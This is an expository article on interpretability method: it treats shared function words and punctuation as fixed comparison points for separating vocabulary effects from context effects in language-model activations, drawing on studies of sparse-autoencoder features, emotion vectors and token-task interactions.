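# Function words and punctuation as fixed comparison points in the analysis of language-model activations

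## Tokens, activations and function words

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. For every piece it reads, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out how the model works. They often compare the numbers from two kinds of text. A difference between honest and dishonest answers, for example, may mean that the model represents honesty. It may also come from the different words in the answers, because the numbers depend heavily on which word the model is reading. Researchers can control for this by comparing only places where the same common word or punctuation mark, such as "the" or a comma, appears in both kinds of text. Any remaining difference must come from the surrounding text or from the position of the word or mark in it.

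### From a sentence to an activation

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that a model both takes in tokens and builds its output from them.

Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe step by step. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large collection of documents, and makes that pair a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Before any merging, it splits the documents in front of each space and punctuation mark, so no merge runs across two words, and a word in mid-sentence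 usually carries the space in front of it. Frequent words such as "the" become single tokens early, while rare words tend to stay split into several tokens.

A model's vocabulary can have several entries for the same word or punctuation mark. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) lists the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. On that list, "the" with a space before it, "The" with a space before it and "The" without one are three separate entries. A full stop and a full stop followed by a line break are also separate entries. Token identity means which vocabulary entry is at a given position, regardless of the surrounding text.

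A typical tokenizer splits the sentence "You were kind, and I am grateful." into nine tokens, the fourth of which is the comma. The model looks up each token in its embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes this table as a learned matrix whose output, combined with information about position, starts the computation. Some models add the position information at this point, while others add it later, during attention. The comma's row is the same in every text. Researchers also call the embedding layer "layer 0" because no information from the context has entered yet.

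From there the vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here the feed-forward term comes from a small network that works on each position separately, and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Counting layer 0, a nine-token sentence would therefore yield 9 × 33 = 297 activations.

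Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains how one of them operates. The head reads the residual stream through three learned matrices, which produce queries, keys and values. It weights each position it can draw on by how well the key there matches the query at the current position, then moves the values according to those weights. At the comma in the example, a head might put most of its weight on "kind", take a transformed copy of the vector there, and add it to the comma's residual stream. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "grateful" cannot affect the comma, though it can affect the full stop at the end.

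For a stripped-down model it is possible to write out the result. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a case in which a head copies from a single earlier token. Applied to the example, with $e$ for a token's starting vector, $p$ for a vector that encodes position and $W$ for the head's matrices multiplied together, the activation at the comma is

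$$h = e_{\text{comma}} + p_4 + W\,(e_{\text{kind}} + p_3)$$

The sum in that paper has eight terms after a second head, because that head copies from a position that had already picked up material from elsewhere. Real models are more complicated, since their feed-forward networks transform the mixture at every layer, but the equation still shows why an activation at a comma encodes both the fact that the token is a comma and a trace of what came before. Changing "kind" to "rude" leaves the first two terms unchanged, and the formal argument for comparing a token with itself starts from this fact.

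At the last layer, the model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token, so by then the vector at a comma must encode which tokens are likely to follow, such as "and". Activations in late layers may therefore differ between texts partly because the model predicts different continuations.

A token's contextual vector retains the token's identity but also varies with context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that some function recovers the word from its contextual vector, provided that no two occurrences in different sentences have exactly the same vector. This is an existence proof, and such a function could be hard to find. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) compares "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with a version that replaces "day" with "walk" and "park" with "beach". At layer 8, the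 activation at the unchanged "a" moved by 6.62, measured as the length of the difference between the two vectors, and the activation at the punctuation mark moved by 2.78. These figures come from one pair of sentences, so they can only illustrate the effect.

The shift at "a" can happen only in a model that reads in both directions, because "a" comes before both of the changed words. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that in a left-to-right model, a word near the start of a sentence has less context to draw on, so a weak difference there may be due more to the word's position than to the model.

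### Function words, content words and punctuation

Function words, such as "the", "of", "and", "is" and "they", have a mainly grammatical role. Content words, such as nouns, adjectives and most verbs, carry most of a sentence's meaning. According to *Closed Class Categories (Function Words)*, a chapter of an open linguistics textbook, a category of function words may have only a few dozen members and rarely gains a new one, while categories of content words have many thousands. The border between the two is blurry, and *Parts of speech*, a draft textbook chapter, puts prepositions near it because "of" is very hard to define and "under" is much easier. Punctuation marks aren't words, and Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, a widely used set of grammatical labels, groups them under "other".

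All of these are categories of words, and models work with tokens, so the terms fit only roughly. Researchers have bridged the gap in several ways:

- **By grammar.** *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) counts determiners and prepositions as function words, counts nouns, verbs and adjectives as content words, and keeps punctuation apart. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) likewise uses three groups: content, function and other.
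- **By a fixed list.** *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) checks each token against 101 articles, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliaries and conjunctions, and admits that the result is coarse.
- **By frequency.** Zhang and colleagues counted a sample of one billion tokens and labelled the most frequent ones "function tokens" until the set covered 40% of the text. That took just 122 tokens.

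The frequency rule is easy to apply to any vocabulary, but it classifies some tokens strangely. It counts "time", "people", the ending "ing" and the ten digits as function tokens, but not "under". A claim about "function tokens" in one paper may therefore not apply to "function words" in another.

When comparing two kinds of text, how often a token appears in both matters more than how it is classified. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the comma makes up 3.6% of all tokens and appears in 95% of documents, and "the" appears in 91%. A word like "grateful" would be rare in angry text, and might well be sarcastic when it did appear. The activations at common tokens also seem to hold a good deal of context. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that the preceding text is easiest to reconstruct from the activations at determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest from those at nouns and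 adjectives.

### Averages, probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to compare two sets of activations is to average each set and subtract:

$$d = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B$$

The result, called the difference of means, is a vector. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and new activations can be compared with its direction. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used it on the text that models write while working through mathematics problems. They labelled stretches of this text with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or deducing a conclusion, and compressed the activations to seven dimensions chosen to keep the operations apart. For each operation, they subtracted the average of all the other stretches from the average of its own and scaled the result to length one. Projecting a new activation onto that direction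 gives a score for how strongly it resembles the operation.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. The researcher trains it on labelled examples and tests it on new ones. Success is often measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe that Jeong and colleagues built for the model Qwen3-8B reached 0.937, averaged over the eight operations. Even a classifier given only the words of the text, without activations, reached 0.849. Marques and colleagues, citing an earlier survey of the field, also note that a successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

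A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation apart without being told what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions, or features:

$$h \approx c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_n f_n$$

Training penalises poor reconstruction and a large number of non-zero weights, so each activation ends up with only a few active features out of a very large set. The SAE that Zhang and colleagues applied to Google's Gemma 2 9B has about a million features. Many features match something a person can name. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known case, a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They also explain that a feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up could equally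 be a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks, so to confirm the name, researchers must also check that it is inactive, or nearly so, for everything else.

### The method

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers hostility. She runs many friendly and many hostile conversations through the model and keeps only the activations at commas in a chosen layer. She then averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Since every comma starts from the same row of the embedding table, any difference must come from the commas' positions or the text before them. That text may differ in topic or length as well as tone, so the result is not yet evidence of hostility. She can repeat the comparison at "the", "of" and the full stop to see whether the differences point the same way. In this example, the comma is the fixed token, and friendly and hostile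 are the two conditions.

This method has no agreed name and no known founding paper, so a description has to be pieced together from work that uses it in passing or under other names. Marques and colleagues call a word that recurs in different subject areas a "bridge form" and summarise the principle as "Fix the form, vary the context". Their examples are content words such as "current", which means one thing in physics and another in banking. The 2020 work on information-theoretic probing uses a related device called "type-level control functions", which take the word's identity alone as a baseline to show how much the contextual vector adds.

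The comparison by Jeong and colleagues is the closest to the comma example, though they present it as one check among several. For pairs of operations, they took the tokens common in both. For deduction and breaking a problem into parts, these were "a", "is", "of", "so", "that", "the" and "to". In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the scores of these tokens from the two operations were largely intermixed. They gradually separated in the middle and later layers, then mixed again in the final layer.

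## How the current word distorts comparisons between contexts

Researchers still rarely compare only the tokens that two kinds of text share. More often, they average the activations over every token in each text, or look for features that become highly active anywhere in it. Both procedures can pick up differences in vocabulary. Suppose "wait" makes up 1% of the tokens in step-by-step solutions to problems and almost none of the tokens on ordinary web pages. The activations at "wait" then have a weight of 1% in the average for the solutions, and most of their contribution remains after the researcher subtracts the average for the web pages. The researcher may well call the resulting direction "reasoning", even though part of it reflects only how often "wait" appears. Collecting more text doesn't help, since it only measures the same imbalance more precisely.

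Part of the difference in activations between two conditions is a composition effect, which arises because the conditions contain different tokens in different proportions. Its size depends on how much the vocabularies differ and on how strongly the activations reflect the current token.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used six open-weight models to test the kind of SAE feature that earlier studies had linked to reasoning. They compared reasoning text with general web text. The reasoning text came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them into 64-token pieces.

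To find candidates, they followed the usual practice of contrasting the two kinds of text. They recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, so that every text contributed one number per feature. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread $s$ of the individual values:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

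The 100 highest-ranking features became the candidates. The main experiments covered 14 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across these configurations, conventionally a medium to large effect, so by this measure alone they would have looked like reasoning features.

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens at which each candidate feature was most active in the reasoning text and put a few of them into web text. A feature that tracks reasoning should hardly react to a few stray words. For each candidate, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, trying eight kinds of alteration. Four used three single tokens from the feature's top ten, placed at the start, scattered through the passage, substituted for random words or inserted as a comma-separated list. The other four used sequences of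 two or three tokens, which also carried a short context. Some of these sequences were the pairs and triples that activated the feature most, while others kept a top token together with the words that usually came before it.

Each feature's class depended on the strongest effect that any of the eight methods produced:

| Class | Effect of the insertion (Cohen's d) | Share of candidates, by configuration |
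|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 10–55% |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight, which used further models and other ways of ranking features, widen it to 43–96%. The range also counts small effects, and in some models almost all the effects were small. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates showed a large effect, so dependence on a few words varies a great deal across models and their SAEs.

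Half of the methods inserted more than single words, so a positive result does not prove that one word was enough, although it often was. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, tested with the mathematics problems, putting three tokens at the start produced the strongest effect for about 70% of the features. This configuration had the fewest token-driven features, but inserting tokens still raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning text.

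The paper offers a simplified model of why SAEs might favour such cues. It writes an activation from reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation over $k-1$ other directions, standing for the many ways to phrase and order an argument. SAE training often penalises the total size of the weights, by a factor $\lambda$. If all the directions are at right angles, the best solution shrinks every weight by $\lambda/2$ and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. The cue occupies a single direction and keeps a weight of $a - \lambda/2$. The rest spreads thinly over many directions, and most of it disappears.

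With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and 100 other directions, the cue's weight falls from 1 to 0.7. A typical weight in the other directions is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.3, and the paper's formula implies that at most about 0.3% of their combined squared weight survives. Real training is more complicated, and the authors present the model only as motivation for their experiments.

Ma and colleagues took 248 of the remaining, context-dependent features from the main experiments and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each one detected and write counterexamples. These were passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active when someone set out a plan in the first person, with words such as "effectively" and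 "first". It was also active on an account of stocking a break room with coffee, and inactive on an arithmetic problem about stickers that Gemini had reworded without "I". Gemini also made the final classification, and some of its paraphrases arguably removed deliberation along with the wording, so this evidence is weaker than that from the insertion test.

If the classification is right, it complicates the fixed-token method too. Features like this one respond to a style of phrasing that extends over several words, so the activation at a comma in such a sentence may partly reflect that style, and comparing commas would not remove the effect.

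Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning can be coupled. A model that writes "wait" may really be going back over a step, and the word may be part of how it does so. A feature could respond partly to the cue and partly to the reasoning, or information about reasoning could be spread across many features, and the experiments rule out neither. Controlling for vocabulary may therefore also remove some of what the researcher wants to study.

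These results can't be converted directly into an error in averages over all tokens. The tests used the highest activation in each text, so one strongly activating token was enough to raise the score. In an average over 64 tokens, three inserted tokens have a weight of less than 5%. Another measurement in the paper is more relevant to averages. For 30% to 78% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, 30 vocabulary entries accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. An average of such a feature over all tokens would depend heavily on how often those entries occur.

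### Token identity across the layers

A token's identity can remain recoverable even in a model's last layer, so working in later layers may not avoid much of the problem. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested this across the layers of BERT, an early model that reads in both directions. They trained a linear map to recover from each activation the vector that had entered the model at the same position. Even from the last layer, it identified 93% of tokens correctly, although the candidates were only the tokens of the same passage, 58 on average.

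They also estimated how sensitive each activation was to each token in the passage. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Context can therefore have most of the influence on an activation even when the token is still easy to recover from it.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) set a harder task for newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in which a probe had to pick the current token out of the whole vocabulary. For each layer, they trained a linear map and chose the token whose embedding was closest in direction to the map's output. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the model, partly recovered in later layers, and dropped again near the end.

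They also tested whether shared words can outweigh meaning. Each test item consisted of three texts, for example:

- the original, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- a distractor, "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor:

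$$D(\text{original}, \text{paraphrase}) < \min\{D(\text{original}, \text{distractor}),\ D(\text{paraphrase}, \text{distractor})\}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two vectors after scaling both to length one. If the distances depended on neither words nor meaning, the model would pass about a third of the time. Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 comparisons on factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset and used 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions that includes the motorcycle example. They repeated the test at every layer.

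Failures occurred throughout the models but became less common in the later layers. Further training for comparing meanings helped. Models with this training were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place, but they still struggled with captions in which only a property or relation had changed, such as "inside" to "outside".

The failures were most common in the middle layers, where the probe also had the most trouble recovering the token. Low probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee that words have no influence on a layer, since the influence may take a form that the linear map cannot undo. The middle layers also did worse on many standard tests of meaning, so some of their failures may result from a weak representation of meaning rather than a strong representation of words.

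Rizwan and colleagues represented each text either by the average activation over all its tokens or by the activation at its last token. The average generally did better, clearly so on CounterFact but often only slightly on SugarCrepe++. This is not clear evidence for averaging, because the last-token version has its own vocabulary problem. In one CounterFact item, the original and the distractor both end in "originally from", while the paraphrase ends in "native to". The last-token version therefore compares "from" with "from" for the pair that should be far apart, and "from" with "to" for the pair that should be close. An average dilutes this mismatch among the other words. A fair test of single positions would need all three texts to end in the same token and, ideally, to have the same length.

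The test also compares individual short texts, where a single changed word has a large effect. In an average over thousands of texts, the wording of any one text hardly matters, and only vocabulary differences that recur throughout a condition remain. The pass rates show that shared wording can hide a difference in meaning, but they don't measure how far off an average over a large collection would be.

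### Emotion vectors from whole stories

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides a more direct measurement, because its vectors are averages over nearly all the tokens in a text. The study repeats earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Gemma 2 27B instead. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran them through Gemma, averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, and then averaged over the stories for each emotion. Subtracting the average for all emotions gave one vector per emotion and layer. Hollowell then removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues.

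The main analysis used layer 31 of 46. In that layer, the vectors varied most along two directions that corresponded roughly to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is). The directions' correlations with human ratings were 0.72 and 0.67, respectively.

Hollowell applied the same procedure to the embedding layer to see how much of this structure requires any processing. Differences between the averages at that layer can come only from which tokens the stories contain and how often they appear.

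| Measure | Embedding layer | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the whole arrangement to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In the embedding layer, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already have a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction, and the arrangement of all 171 emotions closely resembles the one in layer 31. The emotions' names can't explain this, because Claude was told not to use them and Hollowell found no violations in a sample of 300 stories. Presumably the other words differ enough between emotions to produce the pattern, with frightened characters hearing footsteps and cheerful ones laughing. A researcher who looked only at layer 31 could easily credit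 the model's processing with a pattern that is largely present in the word counts.

However, the correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 do not show that words account for two thirds of the valence in layer 31, because correlations don't add up that way. The model may also work out from the context what the vocabulary suggests. Vocabulary and context would then produce much the same arrangement, and an average over all tokens could not separate them.

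Arousal seems to be different, since little of it is present in the embedding layer. The contrast is smaller without the clean-up step, because the correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.62. Hollowell also doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appears as a separate axis only in later layers and with the full set of emotions.

In another test from the same study, Hollowell ran 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) through the model and found the token at which each emotion vector matched the activation most strongly. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this peak fell on a token without conceptual content: a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace or a function word. That is a minimum, since Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining peaks, on content words, suited the emotion. Numerals were the largest group, with 36 vectors. One of the document collections replaces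 people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1", and the peaks often fell on the digit. Eight of ten vectors for joyful emotions shared the same peak.

Random directions also often peak on tokens without conceptual content. Hollowell ran 200 of them through the same procedure, and 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, against 51.5% for the emotion vectors in that comparison. The emotion vectors thus favour content words more than random directions do, but much of their remaining tendency to peak on other tokens seems to come from the model or the documents. The emotion vectors also do more than detect the names of emotions. Among the documents that activated them most, 148 contained the emotion's name, and the peak fell on it in only nine.

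The passages around the peaks usually suited the emotion, but for "desperate" and "surprised" most did not. A single peak is therefore poor evidence of what a direction represents. It is also poor evidence against the averages, because it is an extreme value from one collection of documents, while each vector comes from more than a thousand stories. Hollowell leaves open whether a peak on a punctuation mark is an accident or a place where the model collects the sentiment of the passage.

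Of these results, the embedding-layer baseline is the most informative about averaging over all tokens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context. Arousal could rise between the embedding layer and layer 31 because of context, or because the layers also transform each token's own vector. They might make "screamed" more distinctly agitated in every text where it occurs, regardless of what comes before. Averages over all tokens would then show a stronger arousal axis even if context contributed nothing. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the same token in stories about different emotions.

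## What a comparison at the same token isolates

If we compare "screamed" only with "screamed", or a comma only with a comma, the result doesn't depend on how often each condition uses the token. It measures a specific part of the overall difference between the conditions, and we can identify that part with simple arithmetic.

### Composition and context in one average

Let $p_A(v)$ be the share of token $v$ among all tokens in condition A, and $m_A(v)$ the average activation at that token in A. The average over the whole condition is then the sum of $p_A(v)\,m_A(v)$ over all tokens, and the same goes for B. Subtracting one average from the other and rearranging gives

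$$\bar h_A-\bar h_B=\sum_v \big(p_A(v)-p_B(v)\big)\,\frac{m_A(v)+m_B(v)}{2}\;+\;\sum_v \frac{p_A(v)+p_B(v)}{2}\,\big(m_A(v)-m_B(v)\big)$$

The first sum is the composition effect, which is zero if every token is equally common in both conditions. The second sum adds up the within-token differences, each weighted by the token's average share. It is zero if every token has the same average activation in both conditions.

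The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this split in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains that it grew out of methods for finding, for example, how much of the difference between two death rates comes from the populations' ages. Riffe (2024) describes it as partitioning the difference between two weighted means. An average over tokens is also a weighted mean, with tokens in place of age groups.

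Take a feature and two conditions that contain only two tokens:

| Token | Share in A | Share in B | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 80% | 20% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| comma | 20% | 80% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Over all tokens, the feature averages 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3 in A and 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2 in B, a difference of 1.1. The composition effect is 0.6 × 2.25 − 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.6, and the within-token differences contribute 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. More than half of the pooled difference therefore comes from A having more of "the", since the feature is more active on "the" than on commas in both conditions. Comparing A and B only at commas, or only at "the", gives a difference of 0.5.

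Context can affect the two tokens differently. If it raised the feature by 1.0 at "the" and not at all at the comma, the averages in A would be 3.0 and 1.0, and the pooled difference would be 1.4. The formula would assign 0.9 to composition and 0.5 to context. That 0.5 is the midpoint between the within-token differences weighted by A's shares, which come to 0.8, and by B's, which come to 0.2. Kitagawa also devised a version with a third term for the interaction between composition and rates. With B as the baseline, it gives 0.6 for composition, 0.2 for context and 0.6 for the interaction. Comparing A and B at one token at a time requires no weights and gives a difference of 1.0 at "the" and 0 at the comma.

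The formula holds for each number in an activation, so it also holds for whole vectors and for their projections onto a direction. It doesn't hold for the highest activation in a text, which Ma and colleagues used to rank features. The lengths of the two parts also don't have to add up to the length of the pooled difference. If the parts point in opposite directions, the pooled difference can be small even when context has a large effect.

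The formula also requires an average for every token in each condition. If "wait" never occurs in B, the researcher has to leave it out or count it entirely as composition.

We label the second part "context" by process of elimination. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which applies the method to deaths among women and men, warns that the decomposition is arithmetic and does not by itself identify a mechanism.

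### The check at layer 0

The model's architecture limits where a difference between activations at the same token can come from. An activation is the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added to it, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) shows for the last layer. Averaging the activations at commas in each condition and subtracting one average from the other removes the comma's embedding. This leaves only differences in what the layers added and in any position vector added at the start. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so they can enlarge or reshape a difference but not create one. A difference that is absent at layer 0 must therefore have entered through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens and, in many models, information about position.

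Marques and colleagues call this a "structural guarantee" because it doesn't require trusting the model's behaviour or listing the word's meanings. Researchers can also use it to test their code. In a model that handles position entirely within attention, the within-token difference at layer 0 must be zero, apart from rounding. Any other result indicates a mistake, such as treating "the" and "The" as one token or reading the activations one position too late.

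GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, so the difference at layer 0 between the two sets of commas equals the difference between their average position vectors. In a model where the layer 0 difference is exactly zero, position can still influence later layers.

Subtracting the starting vector from every activation might seem simpler, but it may not separate the effect of context from the token's identity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, subtracted the starting vectors from the vectors that enter the feed-forward networks of GPT-2 Medium. The starting vectors had a length of about 3.1, while the length of the remainder grew from 6.3 in an early layer to 9.7 in the last. The two had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so the remainder partly cancelled the starting vector. Balogh suggests that context overwrites the token's identity as the text passes through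 the layers.

But the remainder also contains everything that the layers do to a token regardless of context. If they cancel part of the comma's embedding every time a comma occurs, that change remains after the subtraction and is mistaken for an effect of context. Comparing commas across two conditions avoids this error because the cancellation is the same in both. It therefore also deals with the problem in the emotion study, where the layers might shift the representation of "screamed" towards agitation in every text.

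### Context as seen from one token

The token still matters after its own contribution is removed, because attention depends on it. The query at each position comes from the activation there, so the model could attend to different earlier words from a comma than from a "the" in the same place.

Suppose an attention head copies a value of 1 from the word "rude" and 0 from every other word, and a hostile passage contains "rude" where a friendly one has "kind". At a later comma, the head puts 80% of its attention on that word, and at a later "the" only 20%. The within-token difference is then 0.8 at the comma and 0.2 at "the". Context causes both differences, but each measures the effect of context at only one token, so neither is the true size of that effect.

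How strongly the token affects attention varies between heads. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) separates the position-dependent part of each activation from the rest, which includes both the token and its context. An attention score compares two activations, so it splits into four parts: position with position, the rest with the rest, and two mixed parts. The paper applies this decomposition to induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text.

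When a head attended to neighbouring tokens, the position–position part dominated. Such a head attends to much the same positions whatever the current token is. When a head attended to earlier copies of the current token, or to tokens shifted from those copies, the match between the remaining parts dominated. At a comma, such a head would attend to earlier commas or to tokens shifted from them. These three attention patterns are representative examples and do not cover the whole model.

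Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and whose attention scores depend only weakly on which tokens are present. Some of these heads output roughly a weighted sum of the surrounding text, which later feed-forward networks use to detect properties of the whole context. Such a head should produce similar summaries for a comma and a "the" in the same position.

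### An additive model of an activation

To separate what all tokens share from what is specific to one, it helps to write the activation as a sum. Song and Zhong use

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

for the activation in passage $c$ at position $t$. Here $\mu$ is the average over everything, $\text{pos}_t$ is how far the average at position $t$ departs from it, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is how far the average of the passage does. The residual is whatever remains. They estimated these terms from 6,400 samples for each combination of model and dataset.

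On the same collection of web pages, the size of the position term relative to the activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. The context term grouped passages by document. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 between passages in the same group and 0.10 between passages in different groups. The position and context terms were nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with a cosine similarity of 0.05, but less so in Llama 2, where it was 0.19.

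This decomposition has no term for the token. Song and Zhong found token-specific information in the residual and left it for future work. Because $\text{ctx}_c$ is an average over all the tokens in a passage, it also depends on the passage's vocabulary. Passages from the same document may therefore group together partly because they share words.

Adding a term for the token makes the model suitable for comparisons at a fixed token. Leaving position aside, the average activation at token $v$ in condition A becomes

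$$m_A(v) = \mu + \tau_v + \kappa_A + \gamma_{v,A}$$

where $\tau_v$ is the token's usual contribution in any context and $\kappa_A$ is the condition's usual contribution at any token. The last term, $\gamma_{v,A}$, is the interaction, which covers anything specific to that token in that condition. Subtracting the same expression for B leaves

$$m_A(v) - m_B(v) = (\kappa_A - \kappa_B) + (\gamma_{v,A} - \gamma_{v,B})$$

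A comparison at the same token thus removes $\mu$ and $\tau_v$ but keeps the interaction. In the example with "rude", if the comma and "the" were the only two tokens, the shared effect would be 0.5, and the interaction would add 0.3 at the comma and subtract 0.3 at "the".

By definition, the interaction terms average to zero over all tokens, so averaging the within-token differences over the whole vocabulary would recover the shared effect. An average over a few function words may not recover it, because function words could have an interaction in common that nouns and verbs lack.

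### How large the interaction is

If the interaction between token and context were negligible, a comparison at any one token would show the effect of context at every token. Two studies from 2026 measured this interaction.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on artificial sequences that they fully controlled. In one experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of one of three loaded dice. In another, it followed one of three Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each of six symbols coming next, given the current one. The model had to infer from the sequence which die or table was in use. This hidden choice, which they call the task, serves as the condition.

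By the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the activations in every layer of both models. The interaction's share of the variation between combinations of task and token was very different in the two experiments:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
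| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

What the models had to predict probably explains this. The next roll of a die depends on the die but not on the current roll, so the two contributions can simply add up. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol. When Yan and colleagues included the model's scores for the next symbol as another explanatory variable, the scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction in the late layers. The scores' unique contribution rose from about 5% in the first two layers to 86% in the last, while the task's unique contribution peaked at around 70% in the third and fourth.

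Yan and colleagues conclude that the late layers contain only components that compute the prediction, with no genuine interaction between task and token. Either way, the result of a same-token comparison in a late layer depends on the chosen token. Ordinary text resembles the Markov chains more than the dice, because what follows "the" is very different from what follows a comma. The interaction is therefore probably larger near the end of a language model than in the middle.

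They also tested the benefit of controlling for the current token. In the fourth layer of the Markov model, they searched for the tasks without using labels, by finding the directions along which activations varied most and then grouping the activations. The resulting task directions, combined with the token's contribution, explained 90% of the variation when the search controlled for the current token and 81% when it didn't. In a model trained on many more tasks, the directions pointed to the correct task at 99% of positions with this control and 51% without it.

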